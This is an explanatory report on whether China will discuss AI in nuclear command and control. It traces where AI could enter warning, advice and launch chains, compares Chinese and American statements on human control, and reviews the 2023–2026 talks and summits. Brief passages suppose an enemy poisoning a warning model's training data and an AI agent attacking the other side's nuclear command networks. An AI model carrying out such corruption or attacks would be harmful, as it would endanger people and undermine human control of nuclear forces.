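# China and talks on artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control

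## What is nuclear command and control, and what would talks about AI in it involve?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces. The American version is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that it comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. NC3 has to deliver every authorised order and block any accidental or unauthorised one.

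Nuclear-armed states are modernising these systems, and their plans include artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But that decision is one step in a longer process, and most of what AI might do in NC3 comes before or after it. It is harder to say whether China would discuss the rest of the process with other nuclear powers.

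### From warning to launch

Suppose American sensors detect a missile launched from a silo. China's system is simpler than the American one and has less Cold War hardware (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*), but any state that wants to respond to such a warning has to do roughly the same work.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars then track the missile. AI could help identify false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare a heat signature with those of earlier launches, or monitor the sensors for signs of malfunction, which has caused several nuclear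 false alarms.

Machine learning needs a lot of data, but secrecy keeps NC3 data scarce, as Mennesson and Harjani (2025) note in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0 Era*, a commentary for the Singapore research school RSIS. There are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so a model may classify something ambiguous, such as space debris or a routine rocket launch, as hostile. An enemy who gained access to the training data could also corrupt the model in advance.

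Next, officers have to assess whether the signals amount to an attack. The American system raises an alert only when two independent kinds of sensor, such as radar and infrared, both detect the threat. The alert then goes to a command centre, where senior officials check it against other sources. AI could merge the streams of data much faster than people can. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was inviting bids for software to do this for space and missile threats. It wanted alerts, each with a confidence score, within five seconds of receiving the data and preferably within two, as Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. The specification covers systems in which an analyst takes part, those that a human only supervises, and "automated workflows". The project is for missile defence, which shares some sensors with nuclear warning.

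In November 1979, a training tape in a working American warning computer produced a false alarm. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that an AI integrating the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. Recognising the error would require looking outside that data. The two-sensor rule is little help in such a case, because it guards against one bad sensor and the tape imitated all of them. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did make the right judgment when a computerised system showed an American launch. Keating recounts in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) that Petrov decided the warning was false and did not alert his superiors.

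If the warning is judged credible, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the most senior military officers, who describe the attack and set out the options, according to the Congressional Research Service. Software already helps to present those options. With AI, it could keep generating and reordering them as new intelligence came in, and recommend one. The danger at this step is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's conclusion too much. A nuclear crisis would probably leave little time and produce ambiguous evidence, the conditions in which Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects the bias to be worst.

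Something similar may already have happened outside the nuclear chain. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report that American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel because of intelligence that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. An analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Officials had time to check, found the error and called off the operation. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, so the details deserve some caution. If the account is right, it fits a warning that Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, had given a year earlier that AI in ordinary intelligence work can shape what nuclear decision-makers believe without their knowing that AI was involved.

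Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines close to the coast in about half that time, according to an older Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2020). Under launch on warning, which means retaliating after incoming missiles are detected but before they land, everything from detection to the launch order has to happen within that time. The president alone decides whether to launch. AI could give the president some more time by resolving conflicting signals sooner, but it could also leave less time if each side speeds up its forces because the other has done so. Shanahan thinks the risks of much faster decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

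Once the president has decided, staff turn the decision into an authenticated message, and satellites and relay aircraft carry it to bombers, submarines and missile crews. Software can already compose the message once a human has decided. Saltini and colleagues say AI could also find a path for orders while an enemy is jamming or destroying the links, which people cannot do fast enough. The risk at this step is a corrupted or forged message. Shanahan mentions deepfake audio or video of leaders making statements in a crisis. The US Congress evidently had this step in mind when it declared, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities" or the principle that carrying out a launch order requires positive human action.

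At the launchers, AI would probably do routine work, such as predicting which parts will fail. The stakes are still highest here, because nobody can take back an order that has reached this point, even if it resulted from a mistake earlier in the chain.

### The launch decision and the wider system

A rule that no AI may decide to launch nuclear weapons is, in practice, a different demand from a rule that no AI may be used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The first is easy to accept because, as Lin observes, nobody has seriously proposed handing the decision to a computer. It is also easy to satisfy on paper. Lin imagines a chain with no humans in it that begins with raw sensor data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader still makes the decision, which satisfies the rule, but knows only what the machine has supplied and has no good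 way of telling whether it is right.

The second demand would deal with that problem, but hardly anyone expects states to accept it. One reason is that AI is a way of programming computers, which are used throughout a nuclear force, so a literal ban would cover even the auto-complete function in an officer's word processor. Another is that modernisation is already under way. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of sustaining and modernising American NC3 at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, called AI "central" to the modernisation while insisting that humans would keep the final say.

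The boundaries of NC3 are also hard to define. Most of the American systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that the Pentagon's plan to link all its forces through AI-assisted command includes NC3 as a line of effort. A state could keep AI out of every system labeled "nuclear" and still give its leader AI-generated assessments.

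Lin concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can count silos but cannot show what a computer is running, and Lin thinks even on-site inspectors would be easy to fool. Given the state of US-China relations in October 2025, Mennesson and Harjani called it unrealistic to expect the two countries to limit AI in NC3, even if both kept to the 2024 statement.

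How far AI has already entered NC3 systems is less clear than either demand implies. In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues judged that integration was very likely under way in the United States, but Shanahan wrote that September that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. By September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) treated integration as a fact. Part of the disagreement is probably over what counts as AI and as being part of an NC3 system. The rest comes from secrecy, since no state has published how it uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command.

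This leaves a large area between the two demands for talks to address. People often describe it with the phrase "meaningful human control", a contested standard that requires a person to have the information, time and power to change what a system does. Two governments could promise human control in good faith and mean different things by it, because such promises differ in how much of the chain they cover. The American policy of 2022 promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, which seems to include warning and advice. The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

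### What kinds of talks there are

In official talks (Track 1), representatives speak for their governments. Only official talks can produce a commitment, though it need not be a treaty. The 2024 statement, for example, came from two presidents and is not legally binding. Semi-official talks (Track 1.5) mix outside experts with officials, who usually attend in a personal capacity. These officials can hear proposed wording and say what their government would never accept, without conceding anything.

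Unofficial talks (Track 2) bring together scholars, former officials and retired officers. Participants cannot commit their governments to anything, but they can work out a shared vocabulary and get to know their counterparts. What they learn may also reach governments, which need not act on it. After one such dialogue with Chinese experts in July 2025, the American delegation briefed two offices of the State Department, as Peach (2026) reports in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*.

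Technical-level talks, which may be official or unofficial, differ from these in subject. Specialists compare definitions, testing methods, failures and procedures, but do not negotiate limits on forces. They might ask, for example, whether "the loop" in which a human must remain includes the assessment of early-warning data, which Lin says existing promises do not make clear. An agreed answer would be useful even if neither side changed its software, as would a known contact to call when a warning system behaves oddly. Such steps are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary notifications or exchanges of information meant to reduce misreading between rivals. They avoid some of Lin's objection about verification because they rely on openness and cooperation rather than on checking compliance with a limit.

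Full participation would require a government to send officials with authority to speak on nuclear command, accept a standing agenda that continues when relations temporarily worsen, and make binding commitments. A state can send professors to conferences for years without doing any of this, though the conferences may still be useful. Arguments about China's willingness to "talk" often fail to distinguish between attending conferences and participating fully.

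Talks could take place between the United States and China alone, at the United Nations, or among the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). China's declared policy is no first use, which means never being the first to use nuclear weapons. This policy makes second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, very important. Shanahan warns that AI able to track mobile launchers and submarines could undermine a state's confidence in that ability. A Chinese official might therefore worry at least as much about American AI that tracks missiles as about software in a command post, and might see little point in talks that covered only the command post.

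So the question is which of these forms of talks are open to China, and what blocks the others.

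## What has China said about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons?

China's clearest promise about AI and nuclear weapons is a sentence that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. Before then, Chinese officials spoke more broadly of keeping "relevant weapon systems" under human control, and they have since returned to that wording. This could be a retreat or just a habit of phrasing. How much it matters depends on what each version would rule out.

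### The wording before Lima

China first proposed rules for military AI in December 2021, at a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2021). In the proposal, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote, "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control", a line Chinese officials have repeated ever since. The ministry also called for efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time", which presumably means that a person can always stop the weapon.

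The position paper does not use the word "nuclear" or explain which weapon systems are relevant. Parts of it would still make sense for nuclear forces. China asked the major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, and warned against miscalculation, damage to the strategic balance and the premature use of technologies with serious consequences. But the demand for suspension fits drones better than ballistic missiles, which nobody can normally call off in flight. The setting also suggests that China meant conventional weapons. A year later, China (2022) submitted a paper on autonomous weapons to the same convention and again used the phrase "relevant weapon systems", in a passage on complying with the laws of war.

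In October 2023 China published a much wider plan, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which is mostly about civilian technology. Its one sentence on military AI asks all countries, especially major ones, to take "a prudent and responsible attitude". The initiative also has a line about keeping AI under human control, but China gave that duty to "R&D entities", the organisations that develop the technology, and not to armed forces.

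By then France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made a promise specifically about nuclear weapons, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), which they submitted to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 2022. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to match it. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," Dean said, according to Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*. Dean thought such a statement would be especially welcome from the P5 as a group, according to a Reuters report carried by The Edge Malaysia.

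China gave no public answer for several months. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, published before the Lima meeting, reported that experts thought Beijing had signalled general support for human control of powerful weapons but had avoided direct statements on AI and nuclear launch.

### What the two presidents agreed

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They issued no joint document, and each government published its own account. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says that both leaders saw a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* called this the one notable development in an American text that otherwise resembled the previous year's.

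Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the statement was the first of its kind by the two countries and a basic principle on which they could build (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he saw a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. A reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a similar declaration at a summit in Seoul, and asked whether its position had changed. Sullivan answered only that the two sides had not had this agreement a year earlier and now they did.

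Sullivan also declined to predict further steps, which he said would be up to China, and he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward. American officials did not present Lima as the start of a scheduled negotiation, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed one.

China had agreed to roughly what Dean requested for the United States, but bilaterally rather than with the rest of the P5. Its commitment was narrower than the 2022 American policy, which also covers the steps before and after the president's decision.

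The Chinese readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has almost the same sentence on human control of nuclear weapons as the White House readout. It does not include the White House's reference to addressing the risks of AI systems or its sentence about developing military AI prudently and responsibly. A reader with only these two texts might conclude that Beijing had accepted the nuclear principle but resisted talking about military AI more generally.

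That conclusion would be wrong, because about three and a half hours after the readout, the ministry posted a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which contains both missing points. The two governments were evidently working from the same agreed language, and the shorter Chinese text had left some of it out.

The Chinese-language version differs in a smaller way, by making the connection between nuclear weapons and AI slightly clearer. In the text that the newspaper Nanhai Today printed as *习近平同美国总统拜登在利马举行会晤* (2024), the words on nuclear weapons are the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance. In both English versions, they are a separate sentence that does not mention AI and is connected to it only by appearing in a paragraph about AI.

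### Back to "relevant weapon systems"

China had an obvious occasion to repeat the promise a year later, when the State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) on 27 November 2025. The paper has one section on nuclear arms control and another on military AI. The AI section calls for "human primacy" and for ensuring that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". The section omits the demand in the 2021 text that humans be able to suspend a weapon at any time.

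In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute treats Lima as an advance, because China's earlier documents did not specify which weapons human control would apply to. With the white paper, Saalman writes, China "returned to a broader formulation" that was not explicitly nuclear. Saalman takes this as a sign that China's posture is ambiguous and liable to change, and adds that China has never made clear what it means by "human control".

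There is a fair case for calling this a retreat. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) called the white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about 20 years, so China had good reason to include a nuclear commitment in it if it wanted that commitment to last. The white paper's AI section cites the 2021 position paper and the 2023 initiative, but not Lima.

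Chinese officials have kept to the general wording since. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesperson, was asked about American military use of AI and replied that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). On 15 June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva that such systems should remain under human control "at all times", according to a summary from Fudan University, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). The summary contains nothing specifically about nuclear weapons. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that numerous participants at the same meeting insisted that humans must make decisions on nuclear use, although most of the discussion concerned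 conventional war and the United States did not attend.

The other explanation is that the white paper kept to China's usual wording. China had used "relevant weapon systems" for three years before Lima, and its ministries tend to reuse approved language. The white paper's AI section covers all of military AI, including drone swarms and "AI-assisted systems", so a formula about nuclear decisions would have been too narrow. A month earlier, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025) had listed China's principles for military AI in equally general terms: prudence and responsibility, putting people first, and multilateralism. The two documents the white paper cites are both China's own proposals, whereas Lima was an understanding with an American president who had since left office.

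China's policy probably has not changed. Saalman is right about the wording, but it is weak evidence of a change. None of the later statements contradicts what China said in Lima, and a nuclear missile is a weapon system by any ordinary definition, so "all relevant weapons systems" ought to include it. The white paper's nuclear section also describes a highly centralised command, in which units act strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that holds nuclear authority. It would be odd for China to write this while preparing to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

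Still, Beijing had at least three good opportunities to make the Lima sentence part of its regular language between November 2025 and June 2026, before that autumn's summits with the United States, and it did not take them. It seems to regard the sentence as something it agreed with Washington once. That is enough to hold China to the promise, but Chinese diplomats do not bring it up unprompted.

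### Four cases

The difference between the formulas is easier to see with examples. Suppose that a nuclear-armed state is considering four uses of AI:

- AI authorises a launch, with no person deciding.
- AI classifies a missile warning as real or false.
- AI drafts the strike options from which the leader will choose.
- An AI agent, a program that carries out a long task largely on its own, attacks the other side's NC3 through its computer networks.

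In the table, "permits" means only that the wording does not rule out the use. The last column also covers Shen's June 2026 remarks, which use the same formula.

| Use of AI | Position paper, 2021 | Global initiative, 2023 | Lima, 2024 | White paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorises a launch | Forbids, if nuclear missiles are "relevant" | Unclear | Forbids | Forbids, if nuclear missiles are "relevant" |
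| Classifies a missile warning | Unclear | Permits, with prudence | Permits | Unclear |
| Drafts strike options | Unclear | Permits, with prudence | Permits | Unclear |
| Attacks the other side's NC3 | Unclear | Unclear | Permits | Unclear |

The Lima wording is clear on all four rows of the table, but it permits what three of them describe. The "relevant weapon systems" wording might cover more, though nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much. By returning to it, China made its position on the launch decision less clear, but that wording may cover at least as much as Lima did.

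Even the ban on an AI launch has a gap, because a leader could order a computer in advance to fire if certain conditions are met, and then argue that a human had made the decision. The Lima sentence does not settle whether that counts as human control. The white paper's stated aim of preventing "unauthorized actions" does not close the gap either, because the computer would have authorisation.

Whether the formula covers missile warning depends on whether a radar network and its software are part of a "weapon system". Even if they are, China could satisfy the formula by having an officer supervise the software. The drafters probably did not mean to rule out such uses altogether, since the white paper elsewhere lists strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities that China is improving. The American policy of 2022 would require a human to be involved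 at this stage, at least where the warning is critical to informing the president, but China has made no equivalent promise.

Using AI to draft strike options raises the same problem about what a weapon system is, and another about how much AI influences the decision. If the leader picks from a list that AI has written, a human has still decided and bears "ultimate responsibility", as the white paper requires. Jiang's comments in March 2026 may go further, because Xinhua reports that Jiang also objected to "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions". This is the closest any of these Chinese statements comes to addressing decision support, meaning software that advises while a person formally decides. But Jiang was criticising the United States, did not mention nuclear weapons, and did not say how much influence would be excessive.

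It is hardest to tell how these statements apply to the cyberattack. If malicious software counts as a weapon system, the 2021 wording would require a human to be able to stop the agent, but it would not forbid the attack. The 2023 initiative opposes using AI to jeopardise other states' sovereignty, which an attack on their nuclear command arguably does. In the white paper's cybersecurity section, China condemns attacks on "critical infrastructure" but does not make clear whether that includes military command networks. The Lima sentence does not apply, because the attacker is not deciding to use a nuclear weapon. But the attack could feed false information to the other side's leader or cut that leader off from the forces. Both governments could therefore keep their Lima promise while using AI to weaken each other's control over nuclear weapons.

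## What happened when the two governments talked?

Between November 2023 and the summer of 2026, American and Chinese officials held one formal consultation on nuclear arms control and one formal dialogue on AI. Neither led to a second meeting. Any other agreements on these subjects came from summits, where the presidents approved a sentence or two and left the details for later. AI in nuclear command falls under both subjects, but there is no public sign that officials discussed it in depth at either meeting.

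### Two meetings and a suspension

The nuclear consultation took place in Washington on 6 November 2023. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, led the American side, and Sun Xiaobo, who ran the arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry, led the Chinese side. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) lists three measures the Americans proposed: notifying each other of missile launches, setting up a crisis hotline, and keeping the two countries' activities in space from interfering with each other.

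These measures all relate to the problem of false warnings, though none would have limited anyone's weapons. A state that knows a missile test is coming is less likely to mistake it for an attack. A hotline lets one government ask the other about an odd signal. When a foreign satellite comes close to one that detects launches, the approach can look like the start of an attack.

China did not take up the proposals. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told a Senate committee on 15 May 2024 that China had declined a follow-on meeting and had given no "substantive response". This is the American account, and the United States had not answered a Chinese proposal on no first use either. When a senator asked about that proposal, Jenkins knew of it but said that US agencies would have to consider it together, and she questioned how no first use fitted with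 China's nuclear build-up. By May 2024 the two governments had agreed neither on the procedures the United States wanted nor on the promise China wanted about when nuclear weapons might be used.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The leaders of the American delegation were the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

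Washington sent people who worked on technology, while Beijing relied mainly on diplomats who covered the United States. The contrast is limited, since the American leaders were policy officials rather than engineers. Still, a foreign ministry's regional department is an odd choice for comparing how two countries test AI models. It makes more sense if Beijing regarded the meeting mainly as a way to manage relations with Washington. None of these offices operates nuclear forces or warning systems.

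The delegations probably said little about nuclear command. Paul Dean had publicly asked China to match the American promise on human control less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting, but on the eve of the meeting a US spokesperson declined to confirm that nuclear command and control would be a priority. According to Liang and Kuramitsu, the American summary of the talks covered the two sides' approaches to AI safety and American concern about Chinese "misuse" of AI. The Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on exports of computer hardware. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the day as "setting up the table", with no major agreement or concrete cooperation.

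The defence ministers, Lloyd Austin and Dong Jun, met in Singapore on 31 May 2024, the first meeting at that level in 18 months. US officials confirmed that nuclear weapons were on the agenda. The two governments were still talking about nuclear risk, even though China would not schedule a second arms control consultation.

On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, announced that China was suspending discussions with the United States about a new round of arms control consultations. Lin blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes remained open. Diplomats call it issue linkage when a country makes talks on one subject depend on concessions or conduct in another.

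By Jenkins's account, China had already declined a second meeting two months before the suspension, so there were no ongoing talks to break off. Taiwan may have been a convenient public reason for a decision Beijing had more or less made. But the announcement did give China a stated condition for returning, which no American arms control official had the power to meet.

China also kept the suspension narrow. Four months later, while American arms sales to Taiwan continued, Xi and Biden reached their Lima agreement on nuclear weapons. The suspension did not cover the AI channel from Geneva. According to Asia Society, that channel and the State Department's envoy position both ended in 2025 with the change of administration in Washington, so the channel's end should not be counted as a Chinese withdrawal.

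In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on the subject. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote this in September 2026, a few weeks before the next attempt at talks.

### Three summits in 2026

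Trump's state visit to Beijing lasted from 13 to 15 May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists results ranging from 200 Boeing aircraft to the reopening of the Chinese market to American poultry. AI is not among them. On 19 May, however, China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had discussed AI and "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

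Guo was confirming what the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports. So the agreement was real, although one side left it out of its main text. Bessent described another agreement at the November summit. The official Chinese readout does not mention it, but the earlier case suggests that this omission alone does not rule it out.

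Four months passed before the two sides announced any discussion between officials. Chinese and American teams talked about AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington. Trade negotiators were now handling the subject, which technology officials and diplomats had discussed in Geneva. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent used the meetings to press for a channel through which each country could report AI incidents to the other.

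Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to set up the incident channel. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. The Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), also states at the end that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

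The incident channel is not yet developed enough to justify some commentators' comparison with the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November it was still unclear who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

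It is unclear whether Washington would have to report an incident in which American warning software wrongly classified a Chinese test as an attack and officers caught the error. The announced wording, "AI incidents", is broad enough to include a faulty missile warning, but neither government has said that it does. Bessent had in mind serious incidents involving each side's AI models, which sounds more like a commercial system that has escaped control or carried out a cyberattack. A military crisis line might be the more natural route for reporting a false warning, and the armed forces were negotiating their memorandum separately.

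The third meeting of the year took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump and Xi met alone and then with Vladimir Putin. According to Bessent, the two-way meeting produced an understanding on military AI. The three-way meeting produced a declaration on nuclear weapons. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

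### The American and Chinese texts

The table compares the two governments' accounts of the three summits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September sentences from both governments. The American entries for November are spoken remarks.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May: talks on AI | Not in the White House fact sheet; Bessent mentioned them separately | The presidents "agreed to hold dialogue" |
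| September: name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| September: status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| September: purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| September: next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| September: incident channel | Both agreed to establish it | The same |
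| November: AI in general | Trump: the two leaders agreed that guardrails are good | Xi: the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
| November: military decisions | Bessent: humans should always be involved | Nothing |

The September sentences match almost word for word, so the two governments must have worked from an agreed draft, as they had in Lima. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term since that month, but the Chinese text uses "AI". A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the governments counted the conversation during the trade consultations as the first.

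Neither version of the September agreement on AI mentions weapons, armed forces or nuclear command. Diplomats could argue that the word "risks" covers these subjects, or argue just as well that the presidents never asked for them to be discussed.

The November accounts were drafted separately. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese readout, the two sides "agreed" only to draw up an action plan for the relationship. The sentence on AI reports what Xi said the two countries "should" do. Read strictly, it records a Chinese proposal, not whether Trump accepted it. It covers all AI, civilian and military, and does not mention nuclear weapons.

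That action plan is for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first. Here the two governments use the term for their whole relationship, including tariffs and drug enforcement, so its presence in a summit text does not show that anyone discussed nuclear forces.

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

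After returning from China, Bessent gave three versions of the military understanding in a single interview with the television channel CNBC on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first was that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". The second was that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The third was that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

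These are different promises. The first might cover missile warning, if classifying a signal as an attack counts as a military decision. The other two cover only major military actions. Using a nuclear weapon is one, so on nuclear matters they add little to what Xi and Biden had agreed in Lima. In one way they are weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a launch without controlling it. All three versions go beyond the Lima agreement by also covering conventional war.

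The agreement is known only from Bessent's remarks and does not appear in the official Chinese readout. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent may have described the agreement accurately despite the omission. He was right about the AI dialogue in May, though the White House fact sheet left that out too. Xi should have had no trouble accepting the substance, since his government had been saying for five years that relevant weapon systems must be under human control. But in May the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed Bessent's account within days of the summit, and no similar confirmation of the military understanding seems to be on record as of early December 2026. Xi may also have made the general remark in the Chinese readout, that AI should stay under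 human control, and the Americans may have taken it as a promise about war.

For the moment, the Shenzhen understanding is best treated as one official's description of a conversation. Both governments published the Lima sentence in nearly the same words, so an American negotiator who wanted to hold China to a commitment on nuclear weapons would do better to cite that.

### The three-way declaration

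Trump, Xi and Putin issued a written declaration the same day that addresses nuclear weapons. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three governments reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and pledged to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation of nuclear weapons". They set no date for the dialogue and did not mention negotiations to reduce their arsenals, which Trump wants and China has consistently refused.

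This is a change for China, which in July 2024 would not discuss holding another round of consultations with the United States. AI in warning and command systems would most naturally come up under risk reduction, but Reuters does not report any mention of AI in the declaration. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level, where specialists would meet if they were invited.

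There are good reasons to expect little. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The dialogue has no date, list of participants or agenda, so it could be postponed about as easily as the second consultation was in 2024.

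### The exchange due in November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest public preview of the AI dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The two countries would share methods for testing advanced models and set up the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also expected them to compare ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent used "command" to mean people controlling AI, and did not mention nuclear forces.

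A week later, EconoTimes still described the talks as due. As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a separate session of the dialogue in November. Neither government seems to have named participants or published an agenda, so outsiders cannot tell whether nuclear command was on it.

The two sides may have met without announcing it, or they may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and AI did come up between the presidents. Counting Shenzhen would satisfy the September wording, but it would also mean that the dialogue had so far consisted of one conversation between trade teams and another between presidents, and that the specialists who would have to compare testing methods had not met.

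### When China has taken part

All of these contacts depended on the presidents. The 2023 consultation came nine days before Biden and Xi met in California, the Geneva dialogue carried out what they agreed there, and the 2026 talks came out of summits. China agreed in general terms to human control, an exchange of views, and a dialogue on risks with no set date. It did not answer the specific proposals the United States made in 2023. At least one of these, launch notification, would have required Chinese officials to give the Americans military information regularly, whatever the state of relations. The military memorandum promised in September 2026 could become an exception to this pattern if the two armed forces sign it and it contains real obligations.

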